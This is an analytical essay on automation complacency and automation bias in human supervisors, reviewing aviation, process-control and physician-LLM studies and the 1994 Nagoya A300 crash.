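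Investigators use the word "complacency" freely. Aerossurance reports that when Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005, it classed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them. In one near miss, near Doncaster in 2015, a team had walked back along the line that morning while it was open to trains, and assumed they could do it again after lunch. Calling this complacency adds little to the fact that the workers had already taken the risk once without an accident.

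Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard. They modeled the best way to divide attention in this kind of flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each pattern of looking. They then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. According to the model, the best pattern is the same however reliable the automation is. People with constant, highly reliable automation looked at the wrong times or in the wrong amounts, which made their monitoring less efficient than it could have been. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson point out that complacency should have made it worse.

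By this measure, the operators fell short of the best they could do but were not growing careless. The strength of this conclusion depends on whether the model uses the right penalty for a missed failure, which no experiment can settle for a real control room.

The 1993 results partly answer the objection. People with the alternating program caught far more failures than the others, although everyone had ten seconds to catch each one and did the same other tasks equally well. The others could apparently have looked at the gauges more often without doing worse at anything else. If so, their monitoring was suboptimal in the sense Moray and Inagaki require. However, this conclusion depends on inferring how often people looked from how many failures they caught.

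### Complacency as a matter of attention

Ten years after the objection, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey of the Berlin Institute of Technology reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a different account. They argued that complacency describes where people's attention goes and need not be a fault of character. When other tasks compete for attention, people move some of it away from the automated task. That can be a reasonable strategy when the automation is very reliable, but it makes them more likely to miss a failure.

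Eye movements are more direct evidence of how closely operators monitor a machine than missed failures are. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded where air traffic controllers looked while an aid warned them of aircraft on conflicting courses. When the aid failed to warn of a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less than those who found it.

The review also covers automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey think it overlaps with complacency, because in both, people pay too little attention to information that would reveal the machine's error. In their model, the tendency depends on the person, the situation and the automation together, and it changes with experience. Each time someone skips a check and nothing bad happens, they have less reason to make the next one, while a visible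 failure gives them more reason to check.

This is a good answer to the charge of blaming the operator, but a weaker one to the demand for a standard, since "too little attention" still implies that some amount would have been right. Fault may matter less to system designers than it did in the dispute, because a supervisor who divides their attention perfectly can miss the same failure as one who has become careless, and designers have to plan for both.

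In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey also found complacency among experts as well as beginners, so it is hard to dismiss the laboratory results on the grounds that students performed the tasks. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Experience can still make a difference, since in their model people should check more after they notice a failure.

### Practice with an aid that fails

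Manzey's group tested this idea with a simulated control room. Participants supervised a space capsule's life-support system, which automatically kept oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within limits. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and named the fault, and the participant had to choose a repair. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, explain that participants could check the aid's diagnosis by clicking on hidden readings, which then appeared for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four particular readings were enough to confirm or refute the diagnosis.

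This design largely meets Moray and Inagaki's demand. The researchers know which readings a person needs and can count how many the person opened, instead of inferring it from the outcome. An operator who opens one of three necessary readings and accepts the diagnosis has checked too little, even if the diagnosis is correct. The standard is stricter than an optimal one because it ignores the time participants could have spent on their other tasks, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

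*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used the simulation to compare operators who had experienced an aid's failures with operators who had only been warned about them. During training, some of the 24 participants met faults for which the aid gave no alarm, while the others were only told that the aid might fail. The first group afterwards watched more carefully for faults without an alarm and missed fewer of them. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did, and they were just as likely to accept a wrong one. Manzey and colleagues report that three quarters of the participants in this study followed a false diagnosis.

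People seem to have learned to distrust only the part of the aid that had failed. They learned that the alarm could fail to sound, but their experience gave them no reason to doubt the diagnosis when it did. Manzey and colleagues note that, across their group's studies, people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. Experiencing a failure can therefore lead people to resume checking, but it probably has to be the kind of failure they will later need to catch.

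The timing of failures also matters. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with the aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they had seen. A failure affected people more strongly than a run of correct diagnoses. This suggests that including a few well-chosen failures in training might offset the effect of long periods of smooth running. But plant operators may go years without seeing a failure, and an experiment of a few sessions can't show how long the effect lasts.

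More checking also does not guarantee that people will catch the error. In their 2012 experiments, Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people who followed a false diagnosis had opened the readings that contradicted it but had not properly taken them in. They compare this to looking without seeing, which the Boeing 747-400 pilots sometimes did with their mode labels.

The main difficulty for an airline or plant that wants to train its operators this way is choosing which failures to stage. Instructors can stage only the kinds of failure they already know about, such as a silent alarm or a false diagnosis. They can't stage the unforeseen faults Bainbridge warned about, and the Berlin results give little reason to expect that practice with one kind of failure will prepare people for another.

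## People who followed the computer against their instruments

In the Berlin simulation, participants had to click to see the readings that contradicted a false diagnosis. Most of an airline pilot's instruments are in plain view, so checking a warning against them may take only a glance. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied whether people make that check.

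They called the habit of relying on the machine instead "automation bias." It leads to two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not point it out, and commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid despite contradicting evidence. The participants in Parasuraman's gauge experiments could make only omission errors, since their program never gave them instructions.

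### A false engine-fire message

For *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick had professional glass-cockpit pilots fly simulated trips during which the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today reported in 2000 that the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of the Boeing 747-400. The researchers programmed the display that carries engine messages to announce an engine fire when there was none. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indications could help them confirm a fire.

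Nearly all the pilots who received the false fire message shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right response but did not follow it, whereas most of the pilots whom Sarter and Woods asked about an aborted takeoff had not known the right procedure.

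Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, writes that some of the pilots justified shutting down the engine by recalling several other indications of fire that the simulator had not shown. The same thing happened in a study that Mosier's group published in 2001. Mosier calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can contribute to it, because experienced pilots tend to see what they expect. A pilot who knows which signs of an engine fire belong together may perceive the whole set when only one is there.

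The pilots may have formed these memories in the cockpit or only later, when they had to explain themselves. Either way, a supervisor's sincere report of having checked the evidence is weak proof that they did.

The pilots' questionnaire answers weaken the defence that ignoring a real fire is much more dangerous than losing one engine, because the pilots themselves judged shutting down the engine on the message alone to be the riskier choice. A more serious limitation is that the study had no comparison group of pilots flying without the automated aid. Aviation Today describes a separate study that made a similar comparison. Only 25% of the pilots who used a traditional paper checklist shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews whose equipment automatically sensed the state of the aircraft.

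Mosier's group also tested whether accountability would make pilots check the automation more. Varying how far the pilots were held to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report the same pattern among students.

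Careful people may both check more and feel more responsible, so the link between the two doesn't show that airlines should make pilots feel more accountable. The part of the study of pilots that the researchers controlled is a better test of cause and effect, and there the demand for accountability did not help. This result gives little reason to think that telling supervisors they are responsible is enough to make them check.

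### The same events with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report of a research agreement with NASA, describes an experiment that supplied the missing comparison. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a PC, doing several tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a marker aligned with a moving circle. They watched their aircraft on a map and pressed a red or blue button each time it passed a reporting point. They also watched four gauges and pressed the correct button when a pointer moved into a red zone, where it stayed for ten seconds unless they responded.

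Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and the gauges were always right. Of the 100 events in the flights, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students without it missed only 0.18, so the events were easy to see for anyone who was looking. On the other six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students who had it followed that instruction 3.92 times on average. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

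The aid was still useful overall, as the average number of correct responses shows:

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Skitka gives the first and last rows directly. The others follow from the average numbers of errors and the totals.)

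With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12 events. On these figures, the aid would have to be wrong on about one event in five before the students did better without it. This assumes that all errors do equal harm and that people would follow a less accurate aid just as readily. In a real cockpit, the events that the automation handles badly may well be the unusual ones, where an error matters most.

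In the table, the students who worked with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 events in 100. The aid would have scored 88 if it had pressed the buttons itself, so having the students check it added less than one correct response in 100. They corrected between five and six of its 12 errors but went wrong on five of the 88 events it got right.

These students underestimated the aid. It gave notice of 94% of events, but they estimated about 81% on average, and they were similarly pessimistic about its instructions. This counts against the idea that people follow computers because they believe them to be infallible. A person can think that a machine is wrong one time in five and still not check it, if checking takes effort and nothing suggests that the machine is wrong this time.

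Students who said that the aid had made them more accurate, or that it had let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map, made more errors of both kinds. They answered these questions after the flights, so the answers may describe their behavior as much as explain it. The aid did not noticeably free their attention for other work, since both groups tracked the circle equally well and found the experiment equally difficult.

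The participants were students using a simple simulator, and their aid made errors far more often than an airliner's equipment does. The comparison still isolates the effect of the aid more clearly than the pilot study could, because both groups faced the same events on the same screen.

### Whether people look at the other evidence

A person who follows a computer's wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have seen that they disagreed with the computer and believed the computer anyway. The remedy depends on which happened, since making the gauges easier to see will not help someone who saw them and dismissed them.

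Skitka tried to separate the two explanations by giving students the conflicting evidence in writing. In the first of three experiments, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft with two engines. They had heard a bang and could smell smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that the first engine was normal and the second was failing. The students chose which engine to turn off 18 times. Each time, Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and whether the nearest airport was close or far.

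The average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Most students chose whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, the students showed no significant preference. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to look for other evidence, not because they discount it once they have it. Skitka found this encouraging because designers can make gauges as noticeable as a computer's messages, whereas a deep-seated preference for computers would be very hard to change.

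The conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. A student who has just read that the gauges are right 80% of the time and the computer 50% can easily compare the two, but no cockpit display states its reliability this way. A third possibility is that people look at the evidence without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues saw signs of this in Berlin, and the phantom memories suggest that some pilots had a mistaken picture of what their instruments showed.

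In two further experiments, one about a car and one about a nuclear reactor, people showed a different bias. One source, either the computer or the gauges, recommended stopping the car or shutting down the reactor, while the other indicated that nothing was wrong. People tended to follow the source that recommended action. In the reactor experiment, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended the shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The preference for action was stronger when a wrong decision to keep the reactor running could release radioactivity. In the car experiment, it disappeared when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous part of town.

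This makes the earlier results harder to interpret. In the flight simulations, the aid's wrong instructions were typically to act when the gauges showed no reason to. Some of what looks like deference to a computer may therefore be a preference for acting when in doubt. The false fire message was also, in effect, a prompt to act, and against a danger pilots have good reason to fear.

Even someone willing to compare the sources needs time to do it. Mosier describes a 2007 study in which pilots diagnosed problems from information that sometimes conflicted. When it did, they took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it, as a good supervisor should. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

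Mosier argues that the design of cockpit displays adds to the difficulty. A pilot has to compare several electronic readings deliberately, step by step, to check whether they agree, because the same number can mean different things in different modes. But designers have favoured pictures and colours that a pilot can take in quickly. These make some abnormal conditions easy to spot, but they also give the impression that a quick look is enough. The two look-alike descent settings at Strasbourg are an example.

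### A second person, a label and an order to verify

If people fail to check their instruments, the obvious remedies are to tell them to check, remind them each time, or have a second person check too. Skitka tested all three with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They used the same simulator and aid, but flew four flights instead of eight. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

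In each pair, one student was the pilot, who used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The other was the co-pilot, who was supposed to help watch the gauges and the map. To represent a co-pilot's other duties, the experimenters also gave this student 75 multiplication problems.

The students received one of three kinds of training. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and a second group that they must. They told the third group the same thing as the second, but also explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half the students in each group, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

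On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone on either measure. Neither the "Verify" label nor ordering students to check, rather than permitting them to, made a significant difference. Students who had learned about the errors followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with the ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same conclusions in the journal version of the experiment in 2000.

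The teaching helped, but people still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. It helped only with commission errors, probably because an instruction from the aid reminds people of what they have learned. When the aid misses an event, nothing reminds them, and to catch it they have to keep checking the gauges throughout the flight, including the long periods when there is nothing to find.

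The "Verify" label failed even though it reminded students at the right moment. It appeared with every instruction, right or wrong, so it didn't indicate which ones to doubt. Students could see after a few minutes that most instructions were correct, and could treat the label as part of the display.

The experiment took less than a working day, so it can't show whether the benefit of teaching lasts. A pilot who hears about automation bias once a year might well forget about it before the next false message. The Berlin group found that experiencing failures affects people more than warnings do, which is another reason to be cautious about relying on explanation alone.

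### Why a second reviewer may add nothing

The result for pairs is the most surprising, because a second person seems certain to catch something the first missed. Crews in this experiment missed an average of 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each miss 31% independently, they will both miss only about 10%, so the pairs should have missed about 0.6 events out of six instead of 1.85. An experiment with 48 crews of each kind would very probably have detected an improvement that large, although it could easily have overlooked an improvement of half an event.

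The calculation fails if the two people tend to miss the same events. A second person helps only by catching events the first has missed, and may catch a much smaller share of those than of all events. If both members of a crew look at the gauges only when the aid announces something, they will miss exactly the same events, and adding a third or fourth person with the same habit will not help. People who rely on the same aid will be misled by the same errors unless at least one of them has another way of finding out what is going on.

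Each may also try less hard because the other is there. Psychologists call this social loafing, and Skitka cites experiments by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) that found it in mental as well as physical work. People in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as when they worked alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching for brief flashes on a screen.

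Older research suggested that people try harder in company rather than slacken, so Skitka had thought that a second crew member might make the first more vigilant. The two effects could also have cancelled out. The experiment counted errors but didn't record how often each student looked at the gauges, so it can't show whether the students in a pair both slackened or worked hard but missed the same things.

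In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka extended the idea of loafing to people working with a computer. An automated aid becomes a sort of team member, and the person sharing the job with it may feel less responsible for the result. A pilot with an aid would then already be one of two reviewers. This explanation would fit the students' own answers about handing over responsibility, but it is hard to distinguish from the simpler one in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that people shift their attention to other tasks that need doing.

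The pairs were also at a disadvantage because the co-pilot was busy with arithmetic and could not press the buttons. A co-pilot who noticed a problem had to tell the pilot within ten seconds. This is a reasonable imitation of a cockpit, where both pilots have other work, but the results are much weaker evidence about a second reviewer who has nothing else to do. People in Parasuraman's experiment who only had to watch the gauges caught the program's failures very efficiently, and a partner with no other tasks might do the same.

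These results show that adding a second reviewer does not guarantee an independent check, though they don't show that second reviewers are useless. Independence is more likely if the second person works from different information, or reaches a judgement before seeing the computer's output and the first reviewer's conclusion.

### Doctors with wrong advice from a language model

The aids in these experiments displayed short messages, such as an instruction to press a button. A language model can produce a fluent explanation of its advice, which might help an expert find a mistake in the reasoning or make the mistake more convincing. A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the effect of wrong advice on 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate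 a model's output critically.

The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and conventional medical sources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

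Doctors with unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, although nobody had to.

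Both averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the second group of doctors did as well as the first on the three sound cases, their first choice was right in about 62% of the flawed ones. On that assumption, they often resisted the bad advice, but their first choice was wrong in almost four in ten of those cases, up from about one in ten.

The trial's term for this is automation bias, which may be too strong for part of the effect. Every doctor had access to the model, so no group worked without advice. A doctor who can't solve a difficult case alone will do better with a correct answer than with a wrong one, even after treating both with proper suspicion. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Skitka's comparison with unaided students separates the two, so it is stronger evidence that an aid can make people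 miss things they would otherwise have seen.

Checking the computer's advice was also harder for the doctors than for the students. The students' gauges were always right, so one glance could settle the matter. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis has to weigh symptoms and test results that may fit several diseases, which takes longer and may not give a clear answer. The trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists several possible causes of uncritical acceptance that would have been familiar to the cockpit researchers, including reduced vigilance, overconfidence in technology and the diffusion of responsibility.

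Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but this is less of a problem for the trial because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and were measuring the doctors. However, half the cases contained an error, far more than a doctor would expect from a good system, so the trial can't show how the same doctors would respond to one wrong recommendation among several hundred correct ones. The research on rare targets gives some reason to expect that they would catch a smaller share of the errors.

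A later trial tested a warning that, unlike Skitka's "Verify" label, changed from case to case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

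This result is more promising than the cockpit label's, probably because the lights showed doctors where to direct their effort. The same doctors received both cues, so the trial can't show how much the lights alone contributed. The lights are also another automated aid. If the three models miss an error and show a green light, the doctor has one more reason to accept it, and the error that gets through is again one that no machine flagged.

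## Pilots who saw the computer's plan first

A route planned by a computer is harder for a pilot to check than an engine-fire message. The pilot can compare the message with a few other indications, but a route combines many small choices, and no gauge shows whether they were good. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how pilots deal with such plans and whether it matters if they see the computer's plan before making their own.

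Thirty pilots from eight major airlines took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They had to reroute flights around storms using a planning program with two screens. One screen showed a map with the aircraft, its route and the weather, both current and forecast for an hour ahead. The other compared the fuel, flying time and distance of up to four routes, and showed the turbulence along each one. The researchers randomly gave each pilot one of three versions of the program, with ten pilots per version:

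- With the sketching tool, pilots drew a route by clicking on one waypoint after another, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- With the asking tool, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within those limits.
- With the automatic tool, they had both of these functions, but a suggested route with no predicted turbulence or rain was already on the screen when the case began.

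The researchers told the pilots in the automatic group that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own. Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order and thought aloud while planning.

### A choice the computer had already made

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms, too high to fly over, blocked a flight from Portland, Oregon, to the Chicago area. All 30 pilots went around it to the north. Of the 20 pilots whose tool could suggest a route, 18 chose the computer's route, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own.

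Part of that gap comes from the study's design, since a pilot drawing a route could match the computer's only by coincidence. A more informative result is that six of the ten pilots who sketched a route stayed farther north, which left more room between them and the storm. Four of the ten also planned a southern route in detail before deciding, which none of the other 20 pilots did.

Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" a shallow label for what those 20 pilots did, because it doesn't tell a designer what to change. They looked for the point at which the tools had led pilots to think differently, and found it at one waypoint north of the storm. From there a pilot could either turn towards the destination at once or stay north for another leg. Turning at once was shorter but passed close to the storm's forecast position.

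A sketching pilot had to choose the next waypoint, so he zoomed in on that part of the map. There he saw how close the shorter leg came to the storm, which led him to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One pilot talked about the storm system moving farther north and new thunderstorms starting to "pop up".

The computer's route already included the shorter leg. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with the other tools looked at the whole route on the national map, where it seemed to clear the storm, and never examined the choice of that leg closely. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues quote a pilot in the automatic group. He compared the two routes on time, distance, weather and comfort, but did not check whether the storm might move, and concluded that he couldn't see any better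 way to plan the flight.

This explanation fits what the pilots said and which displays they opened, but the researchers worked it out afterwards. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts. They had not expected this effect in Case 1, and they admit that they had overlooked the uncertainty just as the pilots in the automatic group had. The extra caution did not clearly help, because the computer's route was also reasonable. Two of the sketching pilots left the original route later than they should have, which used extra fuel.

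### Where the suggestion helped

Case 2 shows why an airline would want the computer's plan. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, the pilots could pass a line of storms to the north or the south. The southern storm looked smaller, but there were headwinds on that side and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. One pilot in the asking group went south, and none in the automatic group did.

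Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind display, so they did not know about the headwinds. But seven of the ten pilots in the asking group did not open it either, and nine of the ten went north. The computer had found the better side for them, perhaps partly by luck, since it searched for the shortest route rather than the fastest, and the two detours were nearly the same length. If it had chosen the other side, the pilots who accepted its route without looking at the winds would have had no warning.

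### A route between two severe storms

The researchers designed Case 3 so that the computer's suggestion would be poor. Thunderstorms were scattered across the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio, some with tops at 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. The computer treated the forecast as certain. When searching for a route with no turbulence or rain, it proposed an eastern one between two large, severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could have merged. If the pilot accepted light turbulence and light rain, the computer proposed a western route, which the researchers considered much better.

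One of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose the eastern route, compared with three of ten in the asking group and four of ten in the automatic group. Smith and colleagues write that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan, but this compares four pilots with one. If five of the 20 pilots in the sketching and automatic groups would have chosen the eastern route with either tool, random assignment would still have split them at least this unevenly about 30% of the time. The result fits the pattern in Case 1, but the groups are too small for it to establish the effect by itself.

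The pilots in the automatic group did not simply wave the suggestion through. The table shows how many pilots in each group of ten planned routes in more than one general direction, such as both north and south of a storm:

| Case | Sketching | Asking | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored an alternative, so at least three of the four who accepted the eastern route had explored one. One of them compared the suggestion with the original route before opening any weather display. He then drew a western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence over the last third of it, rejected it and accepted the computer's suggestion. Afterwards he said that he would prefer the western route. According to Layton and colleagues, several pilots reasoned this way,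 ruling out the alternative because of a single flaw and then accepting the suggestion by default without considering how uncertain the weather around it was.

The comparison favoured the computer's route because the program had selected it for having no turbulence or rain in the forecast, and the display showed the same forecast. The route's weakness was that the forecast might be wrong, and no display showed that. All 30 pilots looked at the radar weather in this case. Skitka had hoped that people would make fewer commission errors if designers made the contradicting evidence easier to notice, but here nothing on the screen contradicted the plan, so the pilots had to use their own knowledge of storms to question it.

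In the asking group, the route a pilot saw depended on the limits he set. Smith and colleagues describe one pilot who glanced at the weather, set his limits at light turbulence and light rain, and received the western route. He compared it with the original and accepted it. This was a good choice, but if he had set different limits, the same brief check might have led him to choose a route between the storms.

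Sketching did not guarantee a good route either. The sketching pilot who went east chose each leg to get away from the nearest storm and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. The detour another pilot drew around the eastern side of the entire storm system used 24% more fuel than the western route. Drawing a route leg by leg makes a pilot look closely at each choice, but he can still neglect the overall plan.

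Before Case 3, the pilots in the automatic group had also seen the computer make two sound suggestions. Everyone saw the cases in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a plan first from the effect of the computer's good record.

### The same test with dispatchers

A computer that plans well in the situations its designers had in mind can fail badly in others, a weakness known as brittleness. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) lists four causes. Designers may be unable to anticipate every situation, may misjudge how the system will behave, or may make a mistake in building it. They may also knowingly use a simplified model, either to save time or money or because the technology allows nothing better. For example, a model may treat a forecast as certain, which causes trouble only when a plan depends on the forecast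 being right.

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the pilots' experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who prepare flight plans and help crews change them, to find out whether the results would hold for other experts. Smith concluded from both groups that a recommendation shown early affects how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the options. A poor recommendation can push people strongly towards a poor decision, even though the usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision.

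Dispatchers plan routes for a living, so the problem probably isn't just that pilots were doing someone else's job. The 1994 study also found no apparent link between pilots' experience and their performance.

### What a finished proposal saves and what it hides

A reviewer who receives a finished proposal doesn't have to search for one, and the proposal may be better than the one they would have found. But people come across the doubtful choices while searching. Someone who reviews only the result has to reconstruct those choices, and may not know that there was anything to decide.

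The pilots' choices allow a rough comparison of the automatic tool's benefits and harms. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 flights resemble Case 2, ten resemble Case 3, and pilots choose as they did in the experiment. Compared with the sketching tool, the automatic tool would prevent 396 slow detours but lead pilots to choose the route between the storms three more times. It would do more good than harm unless choosing that route was, on average, more than 132 times as bad as a detour that adds eight minutes and uses 3% more fuel.

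An airline might well think it was, since 132 such detours add up to less than 18 hours of flying and a severe thunderstorm can destroy an aircraft. But many crews on the eastern route would probably see the danger and turn away in time, so the average harm would be lower. The figure of 132 is only illustrative, because the rates come from ten pilots per group. Even so, a suggestion that helps on nearly every flight can do more harm than good overall because of the few flights where it doesn't.

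When no option is clearly best, a computer's suggestion may also tilt the decision towards the priorities in its program. In Case 4, pilots planned a route around a single storm near Dallas on a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Passing north of the storm saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting that way, and pilots normally pass on the upwind side. Seven of the ten pilots in the automatic group took the computer's northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Layton and colleagues mainly concluded that pilots reasonably differ over how much fuel a wider margin is worth, and that pilots should keep the tools to draw their own routes.

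The researchers did not recommend giving up computer suggestions, because the pilots who sketched routes had often missed efficient ones. They mainly proposed that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. They thought having to choose would make pilots look at the critical data, but they did not test this. Case 3 gives some reason to doubt that it would. Most of the pilots who accepted the poor suggestion had already planned another direction, and they rejected the better route because of its turbulence. The researchers also warned that people might fixate on the set of routes the computer offered.

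Another proposal was for the computer to dim every airway with more turbulence than the pilot would accept, but leave the pilot to draw the route. This would make the search easier while still having the pilot work through the route leg by leg.

They also suggested that the computer could warn the pilot when a route passed too close to a developing storm, or not suggest such a route. Either change would deal with Case 3, but not with failures the designers haven't foreseen.

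The pilots and dispatchers could also review each other's routes. That might add little, since Skitka's pairs of students did not do significantly better than students working alone.

Layton and colleagues advised designers to work out in detail what users will look at and think about with a given tool in each kind of situation, and then to test the tool with real users. They had built the tool in this study and chosen the storms themselves, but they still failed to predict what the pilots would do in Case 1.

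## What aviation changed, and what still goes wrong

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya in Japan. For about 30 seconds, the first officer had been pushing the nose down while the autopilot was pushing it up. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board. Simulator studies had already shown that pilots could lose track of the autopilot's mode, but the US regulator didn't start reviewing all highly automated airliners until after Nagoya.

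### Crew against autopilot

According to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, the first officer was flying the approach by hand at about 1,000 feet when he accidentally triggered the levers that command a go-around, the climb away from an abandoned landing. The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain saw what had happened and told him to disengage go-around mode and return to the descent path. While trying to do so, the first officer switched on the autopilot, which also went into that mode.

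The pilot's control column moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the tail. The autopilot could also tilt the stabilizer, the much larger surface in front of the elevator. The harder the first officer pushed, the further the autopilot tilted the stabilizer the other way, until the stabilizer reached its limit. The two opposing movements hid how far out of balance the aircraft was. When the autopilot disengaged at about 700 feet, the stabilizer stayed where it was. The aircraft was now slow enough to trigger an automatic stall protection, which added thrust. Because the engines hang below the wings, the thrust raised the nose further. The captain took over without knowing the stabilizer's position. He couldn't force the nose down, so he tried to go around, and the extra thrust raised the nose to about 53 degrees before the aircraft stalled.

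In most modes, pushing the A300's control column with more than 15 kilograms of force disconnected the autopilot, but no amount of force disconnected it in the landing and go-around modes. The operating manual warned of the danger of pushing against the autopilot, but the design relied on crews not doing so for long. Little in the cockpit would have alerted a crew who did. The stabilizer indicators were between the pilots, out of sight of anyone looking ahead and hard to read at night, and the warning sound for stabilizer movement did not work while the autopilot was engaged.

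Crews had fought the autopilot in this way at least three times since 1985. At Moscow in 1991, an Airbus A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees and climbed and dived four times before the crew recovered. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that made the autopilot disconnect under a 15-kilogram push in go-around mode above 400 feet, but classed the change only as recommended. China Airlines put it off until the computers next needed repair. The French and US authorities made a modification compulsory within seven months of the crash.

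Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission began its statement of causes with the first officer's accidental use of the go-around lever (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5*, 1996). It also asked Airbus to redesign the override and the warnings. For other crews, the redesign matters more than the first officer's error, because another pilot will eventually make the same mistake.

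### The 1996 review

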